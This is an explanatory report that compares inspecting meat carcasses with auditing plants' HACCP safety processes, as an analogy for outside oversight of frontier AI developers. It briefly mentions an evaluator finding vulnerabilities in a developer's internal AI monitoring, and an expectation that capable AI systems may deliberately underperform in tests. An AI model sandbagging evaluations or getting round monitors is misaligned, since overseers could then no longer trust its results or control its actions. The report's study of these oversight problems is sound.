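# Inspecting AI model outputs or auditing developers' safety processes: what the history of meat inspection shows

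## What is the difference between inspecting outputs and auditing processes?

Output inspection and process audit are two ways for an outsider to check whether a producer's goods are safe. An output inspector examines the finished product, such as a carcass on a slaughter line, a sample of ground chicken, or the behaviour of an AI model. A process auditor examines how the producer works, including which hazards it has identified, how it controls them, what records it keeps, and whether its staff follow its plan.

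American meat inspection has moved a long way from inspecting outputs towards auditing processes. For most of the twentieth century, government inspectors looked at, felt and smelled each carcass, which is known as organoleptic inspection. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) issued rules that made plants write and run their own hazard control plans, under a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). The department's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) verifies those plans and tests products for Salmonella. People who want outside checks on AI companies face a similar choice between testing the models and examining the companies that make them.

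The companies in question are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the frontier as models no more than a year behind the best in existence, and it includes firms that significantly extend an existing model as well as firms that train one from scratch. A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can help break into a computer network or whether it deceives its users. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and which safeguards each level of risk requires. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes the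 provisions for outside evaluation in all three, and each is qualified, two with "as appropriate" and the other with "when available and feasible".

### Four kinds of check

Dividing oversight into outputs and processes obscures some differences that matter in practice. Inspecting every item is different from testing a few and drawing conclusions about the rest. An overseer can also count the people who fall ill without checking the factory at all, which this report calls outcome surveillance.

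| Kind of check | Example from meat | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting every item | A government inspector examines each carcass on the slaughter line | A developer's monitoring software screens what its AI agents do |
| Testing samples against a performance standard | FSIS tests chicken carcasses for Salmonella and allows at most 5 positives in 51 | An outside evaluator tests a model for a dangerous capability before release |
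| Auditing the process | FSIS reviews a plant's HACCP plan and records | An outside evaluator spends three weeks probing Anthropic's monitoring systems |
| Counting harm to the public | Health authorities count foodborne infections | A public repository collects reports of AI incidents |

According to a USDA fact sheet, inspectors at slaughter stand at fixed positions along the line, examine each carcass, and set aside any that needs a veterinarian's decision. AI has only a loose counterpart. Developers use AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) in their research and engineering, and run monitors to flag harmful behaviour in that activity. But the monitors belong to the developer, and no government employee inspects the activity as it happens. Outsiders also can't assume that the monitors cover everything. Charnock and colleagues want independent evaluators to check whether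 they cover the activity that matters and whether anyone reviews the flags.

Inspectors who sample infer the condition of a plant's products from the few they test. FSIS's *Performance Standards Salmonella Verification Program for Raw Poultry Products*, a directive to its inspectors, allows 5 positives in 51 samples of broiler carcasses (young chickens) over 52 weeks, or 9.8 per cent. For ground and similarly processed chicken the limit is 13 in 52, or 25 per cent. Plants at half the permitted rate or less fall into Category 1, plants between half and the full rate into Category 2, and plants above it into Category 3. A broiler plant with 51 results would therefore be in Category 1 with two positives, Category 2 with four and Category 3 with six. Category 3 leads to corrective action by the plant, a review of how it controls Salmonella and, usually, 16 follow-up samples.

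According to FSIS (2024), the 1996 standards are meant to verify that plants have effective process controls. The laboratory tests the meat, and the agency uses the result to judge the plant. A plant can pass even if a quarter of its ground chicken samples carry Salmonella, so passing does not certify any single bird.

Most outside evaluations of AI models are also a kind of sampling. Evaluators give one version of a model a limited set of tasks, typically over a remote connection and before release, and infer from its answers how it will behave elsewhere. For meat, the government sets and publishes the permitted share of Salmonella positives, whereas AI developers set their own pass mark in their safety frameworks.

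Process audits vary in depth. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) explains that FSIS may read a meat plant's HACCP plan and all related records, take samples and make its own measurements. In AI, a shallow example is certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems. An auditor for that standard checks whether management processes exist, but not whether the staff involved understand what they are managing, as *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out. A deeper audit tests whether safeguards work. In March 2026, one staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

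Outcome surveillance is the check closest to what the public cares about. In 1999 researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, estimated that unsafe food caused 76 million illnesses and about 5,000 deaths a year. Coglianese and Lazer call the incidence of foodborne illness the "ultimate metric" for HACCP. For AI, Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, point to the AIAAIC repository, a private and voluntary collection of AI-related incidents, and suggest moving towards mandatory central reporting. A collection of reports is much weaker evidence than disease surveillance because it gives no rate. A rise in entries may mean more harm, more use of AI or more reporting.

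People in AI policy use the word "audit" for nearly all of this work. In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, a talk based on her team's survey of assessment efforts, Miranda Bogen says people sometimes use "audit", "evaluation" and "red teaming" (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) as synonyms and sometimes for quite different activities. She warns that legislators may pass a requirement that looks meaningful but makes nobody safer. Her example is New York City's Local Law 144, which requires an independent audit of automated hiring tools against a specific measure of bias, an output inspection in this report's terms.

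Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar (2024), in *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI*, likewise use "audit" for three activities, all of which they consider necessary. A governance audit examines the developer's procedures and lines of accountability, so it is a process audit. A model audit tests the model's capabilities and limitations before others build on it, so it is an output inspection. An application audit follows a finished product and its effects over time, so it is close to outcome surveillance.

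### Three types of regulation

An inspector or auditor usually checks against a rule, and rules differ in what they require of a firm. Coglianese and Lazer divide a firm's activity into three stages (planning, acting and output) and classify regulation by the stage at which government intervenes.

Technology-based regulation applies at the acting stage. The government prescribes equipment or steps. For example, it might order every slaughterhouse to rinse carcasses with water at a given temperature. Performance-based regulation applies to the output. The government sets a required result and lets the firm choose the method. Management-based regulation applies to planning. The firm must study its own hazards and write a plan for controlling them, but the government specifies neither the technique nor the result. Later writers also call this "macro-means" regulation.

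HACCP is one of their examples of the management-based type. Another is a Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals, which requires firms to plan how to use less of them but not to carry out the plans. In one survey, about 80 per cent of facilities still reported implementing at least some of the projects they had identified.

Which type suits a given problem? If research, monitoring and enforcement cost nothing, any of them would do, since a government could write endlessly detailed technical rules and revise them daily. In reality these things are expensive, and Coglianese and Lazer reduce the choice to two conditions:

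- **How easily the regulator can measure results.** Where it can cheaply measure the harm, or something that tracks the harm well, performance-based regulation is workable.
- **How alike the regulated firms are.** Where most firms operate in similar ways and their technology is stable over time, the regulator can find a good method once and prescribe it to everyone. Technology-based regulation is then workable.

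The case for management-based regulation is strongest where results are hard to measure and firms are varied or fast-changing. Meat fits that description. Inspectors cannot see or smell bacteria. Laboratory results can arrive after perishable meat has had to leave the plant, and contamination varies so much within a lot that getting a representative result takes several tests. The firms also vary, and the products under USDA jurisdiction range from uncooked ground beef to meat-topped pizza.

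The argument assumes that a firm can work out how to make its product safe more cheaply than the government can. But a firm that knows how may not want to, and Coglianese and Lazer model the problem as two decisions. The firm first decides whether to spend *C* on planning. By planning, it learns *M*, its net gain or loss from carrying out the plan. Left to itself, the firm plans if the expected value of *M* is greater than *C*, and then carries out the plan only if *M* is positive.

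They illustrate this with a firm that has a 10 per cent chance of discovering a saving worth $1 million. The expected gain is $100,000, so the firm will plan if planning costs less than that. Now suppose the regulator requires firms to act on what they discover but does not require them to look, and there is also a 10 per cent chance of discovering an improvement that benefits only the public and costs the firm $2 million. The expected value of planning falls to minus $100,000, so the firm is better off not planning. An AI developer would face the same calculation if it had to act on any dangerous capability it found but could decide how hard to search.

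On this analysis, food companies lack sufficient incentive to plan for safety or to implement their plans, because investigators have difficulty tracing contamination back to one plant. HACCP therefore makes both steps compulsory, and the regulator has to be able to judge both. This is demanding, because a government that cannot easily measure safety may also struggle to recognise good safety management, and a firm with the expertise to find a hidden hazard is also better able to conceal it.

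### Where the meat and AI checks fit

The four kinds of check concern what an overseer looks at, and the three types of regulation concern what the law requires, so the two lists do not line up exactly. Carcass inspection is a check on outputs and is closest to performance-based regulation, with a government employee applying the standard to every item. It was weak against bacteria because inspectors looked for defects they could see or smell, and more inspectors would not have changed that. Salmonella testing is performance-based, and the USDA added it to a system that is otherwise management-based. It could not easily replace HACCP because the samples were few and the results were slow. HACCP is management-based regulation, and FSIS enforces it partly through process audits.

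A model evaluation can enforce a performance standard or form part of a management plan, depending on the rule behind it. If a law banned the release of any model that scored above a fixed mark on a test of cyberattack skills, the evaluation would enforce a performance standard. If the law only required developers to run suitable tests and respond sensibly, the same evaluation would be one step in a management plan. Coglianese and Crum list adversarial testing among the practices that a management-based rule could require. Audits of developers fit the management-based approach more clearly. The auditor checks whether the company has adequate controls and follows them, judging by the law where there is one and otherwise by the company's own safety framework.

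Frontier AI looks much like meat on the two conditions, though the reasons partly differ. Results are hard to measure because a general-purpose model has so many uses; a regulator can set a standard test for an AI-assisted car brake far more easily than for a chatbot. The few frontier developers may well resemble one another more than a slaughterhouse resembles a pizza factory, but they are not stable over time. Both conditions therefore favour management-based regulation, as Coglianese and Crum also conclude.

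That would not make output inspection redundant. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) rates model-level reviews as the strongest direct signal about dangerous capabilities, but also as the kind of assurance that goes out of date fastest. These reviews also don't protect against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Brundage and colleagues add that a model can cause harm through its use inside the company without ever reaching the public. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), product testing never counts as sufficient on its own in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and medical devices.

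### Why compare AI with meat?

Charnock and colleagues cite the US meat inspection statute, alongside nuclear and banking law, as a precedent for placing AI evaluators on a company's premises. The two industries are also alike in that their worst hazards are invisible to ordinary inspection: Salmonella does not change how a chicken looks, and a model that could help with a cyberattack may seem unremarkable in everyday conversation. In both industries, the producer knows far more about its process than any inspector does. Meat inspection also has a documented change of regime. The United States introduced HACCP on known dates, and the USDA measured Salmonella before and after. AI does not yet have a comparable record, since the first assessment from inside a frontier developer's own systems took place only in March 2026.

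The comparison between meat and AI calls for caution. A carcass does not change when it is inspected, but Brundage and colleagues expect that more capable AI systems may deliberately underperform in tests. Food poisoning occurs in many separate cases, which authorities can count and learn from, while some of the harms people fear from AI might happen only once. Food inspectors also know which bacteria they are looking for. Any of these differences could mean that a particular lesson from meat does not apply to AI, so each lesson needs to be checked against them once the meat record is clear.

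## How did carcass inspection work, and what did it miss?

Federal meat inspection in the United States began as a way to protect exports. In the 1880s European countries restricted American pork and livestock because they feared animal diseases and trichinosis, which people get from a worm in undercooked pork. According to the USDA Economic Research Service, meatpackers asked Congress for a way to guarantee their goods, and the first inspection law followed in 1890. It covered salted pork and bacon for export. An 1891 law added cattle for export and animals in interstate trade, and inspectors used microscopes to check pork for trichinosis.

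These laws did nothing about dirt in the packing plants. Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* (1906) described the Chicago slaughterhouses in sickening detail. Sinclair's main subject was the treatment of the workers, but the public was more upset about the meat. President Theodore Roosevelt sent the labor commissioner Charles Neill and the social reformer James Reynolds to investigate, and their report confirmed that conditions were filthy. The packers, again afraid of losing sales abroad, lobbied for a law that would reassure Europe.

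Congress passed the Federal Meat Inspection Act on 30 June 1906 to cover plants that shipped meat across state lines or abroad. Inspectors had to examine cattle, sheep, goats and pigs before slaughter and their carcasses afterwards, and to supervise sanitation where plants processed the meat. Plants had to destroy condemned meat in front of an inspector. The act left out poultry because most chickens then came from small farms and people often killed them at home. Congress added poultry in 1957, and laws of 1967 and 1968 extended inspection to meat and poultry sold within a single state.

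By fiscal year 1991 federal inspectors were checking about 81 million pigs, 30 million cattle and 6.6 billion birds a year. The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, described the method in testimony to Congress as "largely unchanged for 85 years" (Harman 1993, *Food Safety*).

### From live animal to verdict

Inspection starts before slaughter. Inspectors condemn animals that are dead, dying, comatose or plainly diseased and, under FSIS instructions, horses with a temperature of 105°F or higher. For chickens, an inspector checks a sample of each flock, sometimes while the birds are still in their crates. Birds that look suspect are slaughtered separately. Inspecting live birds took up less than 1 per cent of inspectors' work in the 1980s, according to the National Research Council's *Poultry Inspection* (1987).

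The examination after slaughter is much more thorough, especially for cattle. Under an FSIS directive, inspectors look at the surfaces of the head and the eyes, cut open four sets of lymph nodes, slice into the cheek muscles and feel the tongue. They cut the lymph nodes to find the visible lesions that tuberculosis leaves there, and the cheeks to look for beef tapeworm cysts, which often lodge in them.

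The inspector next examines the organs and the carcass, following the North Carolina Department of Agriculture's *Cattle Inspection Procedures* (2026). The inspector looks at the spleen and the contents of the abdomen, feels the lungs, and cuts into the heart and the lymph nodes of the lungs. On the carcass, the inspector feels the kidneys, the diaphragm and the lymph nodes of the groin and pelvis, then looks over the cut muscle and bone, the chest lining and the exterior.

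The plant must keep track of which head and organs came from which carcass until the inspector finishes, because disease in one part may affect the verdict on the rest. According to FSIS's *Post Mortem Inspection* (2020), inspectors put a "U.S. Retained" tag on anything doubtful and hold it for a veterinarian. The plant may not wash or trim a retained carcass without permission, since that could remove the evidence. The carcass then passes, passes after the damaged parts are trimmed off, or is condemned. Inspectors were allowed to condemn a chicken for any of 11 reasons.

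### How long did an inspector have?

A chicken inspector worked with both hands at once, using the right to feel down a leg for bone disease, open the body cavity and turn the bird to see its outside, and the left to feel the liver and take hold of the spleen. A plant employee, the trimmer, stood beside the inspector to cut away bruises and remove condemned birds.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Young chicken and squab slaughter inspection rate maximums under traditional inspection procedure* (2022) gives the speed limits set in 1982 for this traditional procedure. On a line with a single inspector, the maximum is 25 birds a minute, or 2.4 seconds a bird. At that rate an inspector would see 12,000 birds in eight hours without a break, which matches the daily figure Harman gave Congress. In 1979 FSIS introduced a modified procedure, with three inspectors on a line running at up to 70 birds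 a minute. One examined the outside of every bird, using a mirror to see its back, and the other two each examined the inside of every other bird.

| Procedure | Maximum birds per inspector per minute | Seconds per bird |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional, one inspector on the line | 25 | 2.4 |
| Traditional, four inspectors, slowest arrangement | 15.5 | 3.9 |
| Modified, inspector of the inside | 35 | 1.7 |
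| Modified, inspector of the outside | 70 | 0.9 |

Lines have since become even faster. In 2026 FSIS proposed allowing up to 175 birds a minute in plants where company employees sort the carcasses before the government inspector sees them (*Maximum Line Speed Rates for Young Chicken and Turkey Establishments*).

The USDA also considered plant output when it set these limits. *Regulatory Impact Statement* (Burbee and Guild, 1979) describes the options it considered after a legal dispute over differences between regions. The department had time standards from 1974, but it declined to enforce them because plants would have had to run 12 per cent longer to maintain their output. Instead it chose the speeds already in force in its Southwest region and added 5 per cent, reasoning that flocks were now healthy enough for inspectors to stop feeling the leg bone. Officials said consumers would be no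 less protected. They may have been right, but the USDA had no systematic data on how much illness inspection prevented at any speed.

### What the senses could and could not find

Organoleptic inspection worked well for its original purpose. The Institute of Medicine's *Cattle Inspection* (1990) credits inspection under the 1906 Act with helping to control tuberculosis and cysticercosis (infection with tapeworm cysts). Both diseases can pass from animals to people and leave marks that a trained inspector can see. Inspectors also kept tumours, abscesses and septic carcasses out of the food supply.

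No step of that procedure detects Salmonella, Campylobacter or E. coli O157:H7 (a strain that can cause bloody diarrhoea and kidney failure). All three live in the intestines of animals that look healthy in the pen, and the bacteria leave no lesions in these animals' organs. They reach the meat during slaughter, when faeces or gut contents touch it, and a smear too thin to see can carry enough bacteria to make someone ill.

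Such contamination was common. The USDA Economic Research Service's *Managing for Safer Food* cites an estimate that in 1991 about 80 per cent of poultry products in shops carried Campylobacter. GAO staff visiting plants saw inspection equipment such as knives, flashlights, mirrors and thermometers, none of which can detect bacteria. Neither FSIS nor the companies had to routinely test raw products for bacteria. One company that tested anyway found high levels of bacteria on cleaned equipment surfaces that had passed FSIS inspection, and changed its cleaning procedures.

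Harman calculated that giving inspectors four seconds per bird instead of two would require 1,700 more inspectors. With the extra time, inspectors would probably have found more bruises and tumours, but no more Salmonella. Laboratory tests of the finished meat can detect Salmonella, so the inspectors' failure to find it does not count against output inspection in general.

### What the National Academies concluded

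In the early 1980s FSIS asked the National Research Council to examine the scientific basis of its inspection programme. The council's committee reported in 1985. It thought the faster poultry procedures of 1979 to 1983 were unlikely to reduce public protection, but it could not judge the overall benefits and risks of inspection, old or new. Although the federal government had been inspecting meat for more than 90 years, the committee found no comprehensive statement of criteria, no systematic collection of data and no complete analysis of what traditional inspection did for human health.

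A second committee studied broiler chickens and was blunter. Its 1987 *Conclusions and Recommendations* (National Academies Press) found that inspection procedures did not significantly reduce contamination with bacteria harmful to people, "nor were they designed to do so". Very few of the defects that inspectors caught threatened public health. The committee did not say that inspection had no health benefit, because there was too little evidence to show that either.

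It proposed replacing the brief look at every bird with a close look at a few, in three stages:

1. A random device would flag perhaps one bird in 500, or one in 5,000, for a much more detailed examination by eye and hand. On a line running at 70 birds a minute, one in 500 means a bird about every seven minutes.
2. Between one in 20 and one in 500 of those birds would stay behind for simple laboratory tests at the plant, for bacteria and chemical residues.
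3. Some of these would go on to a central laboratory.

The inspectors could decide how many birds to examine, but not which ones. Examining birds by eye had no demonstrated health value, but the committee gave it a new purpose. Inspectors would watch for signs that the plant's own controls were getting worse, rather than try to catch each bad bird. The committee also wanted FSIS to identify the points in slaughter where contamination occurs and concentrate on those, an idea that leads towards HACCP.

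The Institute of Medicine's 1990 report on cattle found inspection "still essentially organoleptic" (based on sight, touch and smell), with a field force of about 8,000 people and annual spending of around $400 million. By 1993 the GAO had counted more than 200 recommendations from various bodies for modernising the system.

Few of them led to much change. The law required an inspector to examine every carcass, so FSIS could not switch to inspecting samples. The inspectors' union and consumer groups suspected that "modernisation" meant faster lines and fewer inspectors. Their opposition helped end a streamlined system for cattle, although studies had found it as effective as the traditional one when plants ran it properly. FSIS estimated that it spent half its resources on quality, economic and other matters unrelated to safety.

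### The Jack in the Box outbreak

Doctors and health officials had known E. coli O157:H7 as a cause of food poisoning since 1982, when it sickened customers at a McDonald's in Oregon. In January 1993 a much larger outbreak struck several western states, and investigators traced it to hamburgers from the fast-food chain Jack in the Box. FSIS's *Our History* reports 400 illnesses and four deaths, while the Economic Research Service reports more than 500 illnesses.

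The restaurants were partly to blame. The investigation in Washington State suggested that employees had cooked hamburgers below the state standard of 155°F, and sometimes below the federal recommendation of 140°F. Undercooking had long been the standard argument against tougher rules on raw meat. In the 1970s the American Public Health Association sued to have Salmonella declared an adulterant (a substance that makes food illegal to sell). It lost, partly because the court reasoned that people know to cook meat. As late as 1993, FSIS held that naturally occurring bacteria did not make raw meat adulterated.

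Ground beef weakened that argument. Bacteria on a steak stay mostly on the surface, where cooking kills them, but grinding mixes them through the meat, and many people like their hamburgers pink in the middle. Fewer than 50 organisms may be enough to cause serious illness. An inspector with unlimited time could have examined every animal that went into the Jack in the Box patties and found nothing wrong.

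FSIS's first response included hiring 160 more inspectors, which Harman told Congress would relieve the workload without addressing the underlying problem. In 1994 the agency made a bigger change by declaring E. coli O157:H7 an adulterant in raw ground beef. It allowed no detectable amount and began testing 5,000 one-ounce samples a year. The tests were meant to give companies a reason to prevent contamination themselves, since a little over 300 pounds of beef from the whole national supply was far too small a sample to screen out contaminated meat. FSIS left the legal status of Salmonella in raw poultry unchanged and dealt with it differently in the 1996 HACCP rule.

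### Could inspection spread bacteria?

Inspectors' hands and knives can carry bacteria from one carcass to the next. For this reason, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) recommended in 2011 that inspectors stop routinely feeling and cutting pig carcasses. EFSA ranked Salmonella, Yersinia (another gut bacterium) and two parasites as the main hazards in pork at slaughter, and concluded that existing inspection could not detect three of the four early. It accepted that visual inspection alone would miss some animal disease, but expected detection to fall little where a disease affected several organs. Inspectors could still cut and feel a carcass when they saw something abnormal.

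Buncic, Alban and Blagojevic (2019), in *Meat inspection and interventions to control biological hazards in pig abattoirs*, note that no published study has measured how much bacteria inspectors spread by handling carcasses. EFSA instead judged that handling normal-looking carcasses probably poses a greater risk than the abnormalities it uncovers, most of which concern animal health or meat quality. Studies in several countries also found that dropping the handling increased the risk to the public little or not at all. Visual inspection has since become the EU standard for pigs.

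The United States followed in 2026, with a rule that took effect on 20 July. FSIS no longer requires inspectors to routinely cut the lymph nodes under a pig's jaw or feel its organs, though they may still cut, according to The National Provisioner's *FSIS final rule shifts swine post-mortem inspection to a primarily visual model* (2026). PolicyRisk's *USDA Tells Pig Inspectors* reports that FSIS put the condemnation rate for 2012 to 2023 at about 0.06 per cent, or roughly one pig in 1,600.

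### The case for keeping carcass inspection

Some sick animals still arrive at slaughterhouses. Harman doubted the value of examining every young market animal but accepted that old dairy cows might still need careful inspection. These cows have had years to develop disease, whereas feedlot cattle and broilers are young and much alike.

Inspectors can also spot faecal contamination, and the National Research Council called preventing it the most important part of sanitary slaughter. Visible dirt on a carcass is therefore a useful warning that something went wrong earlier on the slaughter line, though its absence is much weaker evidence that the earlier steps were done properly.

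Inspection also serves animal health and welfare. EFSA cited the 2001 British foot-and-mouth outbreak as proof that disease surveillance needs inspection before and after slaughter, but added that authorities make too little use of the information collected. In the United States, a 1978 law requires humane slaughter of all livestock whose meat FSIS inspects, and an official in the plant can see whether it complies.

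That official also has power over the plant. Poultry inspectors can stop the line with a switch within reach, and they can keep the company from using a dirty room or machine until it has been cleaned. A laboratory result that arrives after the meat has left doesn't provide that control. But most of these benefits come from having an inspector present and free to look around, and an inspector who must judge a chicken every two seconds has little chance to look around.

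## What does HACCP require of plants and inspectors?

HACCP began with food for astronauts. According to Hyde, Hoflund and Pautz, in *One HACCP, Two Approaches*, NASA asked the Pillsbury Company in the 1960s to make food for its crews and ensure it was safe. Pillsbury's team, under the food technologist Howard Bauman, worked with NASA and the US Army's laboratories at Natick, Massachusetts. Food makers usually tested samples of the finished product, but the team found that it would have to use up most of each batch to be confident the food was safe. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one meal in 1,000 is contaminated, a laboratory must test about 3,000 meals and find no contamination, and the tested meals can't be eaten. The team instead worked out what could go wrong at each stage of production and put controls at those points.

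Pillsbury presented the method publicly in 1971, and American regulators built it into their rules for canned food. In 1992 a federal advisory committee on food microbiology set out seven principles. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, the United Nations body that writes international food codes, adopted the same seven in 1993. FSIS's rule *Pathogen Reduction; Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP) Systems* (1996) is also based on them, and made HACCP compulsory in American meat and poultry plants. The European Union requires HACCP of all food businesses except primary producers such as farms.

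### The seven principles, applied to roast beef

Cooked roast beef is an easy product to start with because the cooking step kills bacteria. FSIS's *HACCP Model for Full Cooked-Not Shelf Stable Roast Beef* covers beef that is safe to eat without further preparation but must stay refrigerated or frozen. The example below uses an imaginary plant, with temperatures and times from FSIS guidelines on cooking and cooling.

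1. Analyse the hazards. The plant lists the biological, chemical and physical hazards that are reasonably likely to occur. Raw beef may carry Salmonella and E. coli O157:H7. It may also carry Clostridium perfringens, whose spores survive cooking and can multiply if the meat cools slowly.
2. Identify the critical control points, the steps at which the plant can prevent a hazard, remove it or reduce it to an acceptable level. Here they are cooking and cooling.
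3. Set critical limits. For cooking, one accepted limit is an internal temperature of 145°F for four minutes. For cooling, the beef may spend at most an hour and a half between 130°F and 80°F, and at most five hours between 80°F and 40°F.
4. Monitor each point. An employee measures the centre of the thickest roasts in every batch and writes down the temperature and time. A recording probe follows the beef through the chiller.
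5. Plan corrective action. Suppose the oven fails and a batch reaches only 138°F. Employees hold the batch, then cook it further if that is still safe or destroy it. They also find out why the oven failed and take steps to stop it happening again.
6. Keep records of all this. Before the beef is shipped, someone reviews the entries, preferably not the person who made them. The plant keeps records for one year for refrigerated products and two years for frozen ones.
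7. Verify that the system works. A supervisor checks the thermometers for accuracy, watches employees take readings and looks through the records of corrective actions.

The main advantage of a critical limit is that plants can check it quickly. A laboratory may need days to find Salmonella, but a worker can read a thermometer in seconds, before the beef leaves the plant.

The temperature stands in for the reduction in Salmonella, which nobody can measure on the production line. Federal regulations require cooking to reduce Salmonella in roast beef by a factor of about three million, and laboratory studies of how fast the bacteria die show which temperatures and times achieve that. Their results apply only under certain conditions. Salmonella survives longer on a dry surface, for example, so FSIS's guidelines also cover oven humidity. A plant that copied the 145°F limit but ignored the humidity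 could have perfect temperature records and still sell unsafe beef.

Raw chicken is harder because nothing on a slaughter line kills all the bacteria. FSIS's *A Generic HACCP Model for New Poultry Inspection System (NPIS)* (2021) describes a line where birds are stunned, bled, scalded and plucked, then washed, sprayed or dipped in an antimicrobial solution before their organs are removed. These treatments only reduce Salmonella, so the plant has to aim for an acceptable level, and it has an obvious interest in defining "acceptable" generously. The 1996 rule dealt with this by requiring plants to take account of any FSIS performance standard when setting critical limits, so even the process plan depends partly on a standard for the finished product.

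### Validation and verification

Many people who commented on the draft rule confused validation with verification. Validation shows that a plan would control the hazard if the plant followed it, while verification shows that the plant is following the plan and that it is working. If a plan called for holding beef at 135°F for four minutes, a plant could follow it, record every batch honestly and pass every check of its records. The plan would still not be valid, because FSIS's guidelines call for more than half an hour at that temperature.

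For a validation, FSIS asks for both scientific support, such as published studies of the temperature that kills a given organism, and evidence from the plant itself. Steam vacuuming, for instance, removes visible dirt and bacteria from carcasses in trials, but a slaughterhouse that relies on it must still show that its own staff can use it effectively. In an inoculation study, researchers put bacteria on meat and measure how many survive a treatment. FSIS considers these studies useful but never sufficient on their own. A new plant has up to 90 days of operation to complete its validation.

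The plant must validate its own plan, using trained employees or outside consultants, and FSIS prescribes no method. FSIS does not approve plans before plants start using them, on the grounds that approval would make the government partly responsible for the plant's decisions. It reviews each plan once it is in operation. The plant therefore makes the most technical judgement in the system, at least at first, and a poor judgement may already be affecting production when an inspector finds it. The plant must also reassess the plan at least once a year, and whenever a change such as a new supplier or new equipment could affect the hazards.

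Verification may include testing the product, but only where the hazard is common enough for the results to be informative. FSIS expected poultry plants to find testing for Salmonella and Campylobacter practical. It did not expect beef plants to verify their controls by routinely testing for E. coli O157:H7, because the organism turns up too rarely. Confidence that a rare hazard is under control therefore depends mostly on the original validation and on evidence that the plant carries out the steps it validated.

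### What the 1996 rule contained

The rule that FSIS published on 25 July 1996 had four main parts. Two of them involved testing meat, so the rule was not purely about process.

| Requirement | Who carries it out | What it is meant to control or measure | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written sanitation procedures | All plants | Dirty equipment, rooms and handling | January 1997 |
| HACCP plans | All plants | The hazards of each production process | 1998 to 2000, by plant size |
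| Generic E. coli tests | Slaughter plants | Faecal contamination of carcasses | January 1997 |
| Salmonella performance standards | FSIS, in slaughter plants and plants making raw ground meat | The share of products carrying Salmonella | With HACCP |

FSIS introduced the sanitation requirement after unannounced visits to 1,014 plants between 1993 and 1995. More than 60 per cent of the deficiencies it recorded concerned sanitation, and fewer than half the plants accounted for 90 per cent of those. The cleaner plants often had written procedures, and the agency decided that every plant should have them. A well-managed plant is likely to have both good procedures and clean equipment, so the comparison doesn't prove that writing procedures makes a plant cleaner. But a written procedure gives an inspector something definite to check.

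Generic E. coli are the ordinary strains found in animals' intestines, so their presence on a carcass suggests that faeces have touched it. Chicken plants had to test one carcass in every 22,000 and beef plants one in every 300. For broilers, FSIS treated up to 100 bacteria per millilitre of rinse fluid as acceptable, 100 to 1,000 as marginal and anything higher as unacceptable. A plant missed the benchmark if its latest result was unacceptable or if more than three of its last 13 were above 100.

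FSIS based these benchmarks on what the industry was already achieving. In its national survey, about 80 per cent of broilers fell below the lower figure and 98 per cent below the upper one. Missing the benchmark was a reason for inspectors to look more closely, but not a violation in itself. When FSIS applied its pig benchmarks to 31 plants in its survey data, 11 missed them at least a fifth of the time.

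FSIS had proposed that plants test for Salmonella themselves every day. Many commenters thought generic E. coli was a better measure of how cleanly a plant was slaughtering, so under the final rule plants tested for E. coli, mainly for their own guidance, and FSIS tested for Salmonella to enforce a standard. Plants therefore did not run the test with the most serious consequences. The two tests also measure different things, since a plant can slaughter cleanly and still have a Salmonella problem if the birds arrive heavily infected.

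FSIS dropped two other proposals. One would have required every slaughter plant to use an antimicrobial treatment, and the other would have set how fast red meat carcasses must cool. Commenters argued that both contradicted the idea that plants should design their own controls. In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, the agency removed most of the technology-based regulation and kept a mixture of management-based and performance-based rules. It considered neither HACCP nor performance standards sufficient alone. Without a standard for the result, a plant could keep its process steady at an unacceptable level of contamination.

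Plants with 500 or more employees had to start HACCP on 26 January 1998. Those with 10 to 499 followed on 25 January 1999, and those with fewer than 10, or with annual sales under $2.5 million, on 25 January 2000. Large slaughter plants accounted for about 75 per cent of production, so most American meat came under the system in the first year, even though FSIS counted only 353 large firms, compared with 2,941 small and 5,785 very small ones.

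FSIS (1996) estimated that HACCP would cost the industry $305 million to $357 million over the four years of its introduction, and forecast public health benefits of $990 million to $3.7 billion a year. For a typical small processing plant with two production lines and no raw ground meat, the agency expected set-up costs of $9,662 and annual costs of $8,075, including $6,480 for recordkeeping.

### What inspectors did differently

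Before the rule, inspectors approved many of a plant's decisions, and the agency had to approve blueprints and equipment before the plant could use them. Some companies came to depend on the inspector for quality control. They assumed that if the inspector found nothing wrong, they could sell the meat, even though the inspector could not see bacteria.

Under HACCP the plant makes the production decisions and the inspector checks how it carries them out. An inspector first checks whether the plan covers the seven principles. Later tasks include reading monitoring records, watching employees at critical control points and collecting samples for the laboratory. FSIS also planned to send special teams to examine the scientific basis of plans in more depth, which requires different skills from identifying diseased organs.

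Inspectors also take measurements, and *NRTE/RTE Regulatory Process* (2006), a training document for inspectors, tells them to use the plant's thermometer and follow the procedure in the plant's plan. If the inspector reads 139°F and the employee has just written 146°F, something is wrong with the monitoring. But if the thermometer reads seven degrees too high, both people's readings will be wrong. The check therefore works only if the plant keeps its instruments accurate, which is why verification includes calibration.

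If employees do not carry out the plan, or the plant fails to take the corrective action it promised, FSIS can find the whole HACCP system inadequate and then suspend inspection or, more severely, withdraw it. A plant cannot legally sell meat without inspection, so either sanction stops production of the goods it covers.

Inspectors on the slaughter line still examined every carcass, as the law required, and about 2,000 commenters insisted that HACCP should not replace this inspection. FSIS added the new checks and said it would look for ways to use its staff better. Industry commenters complained that it was adding a second inspection system to the first.

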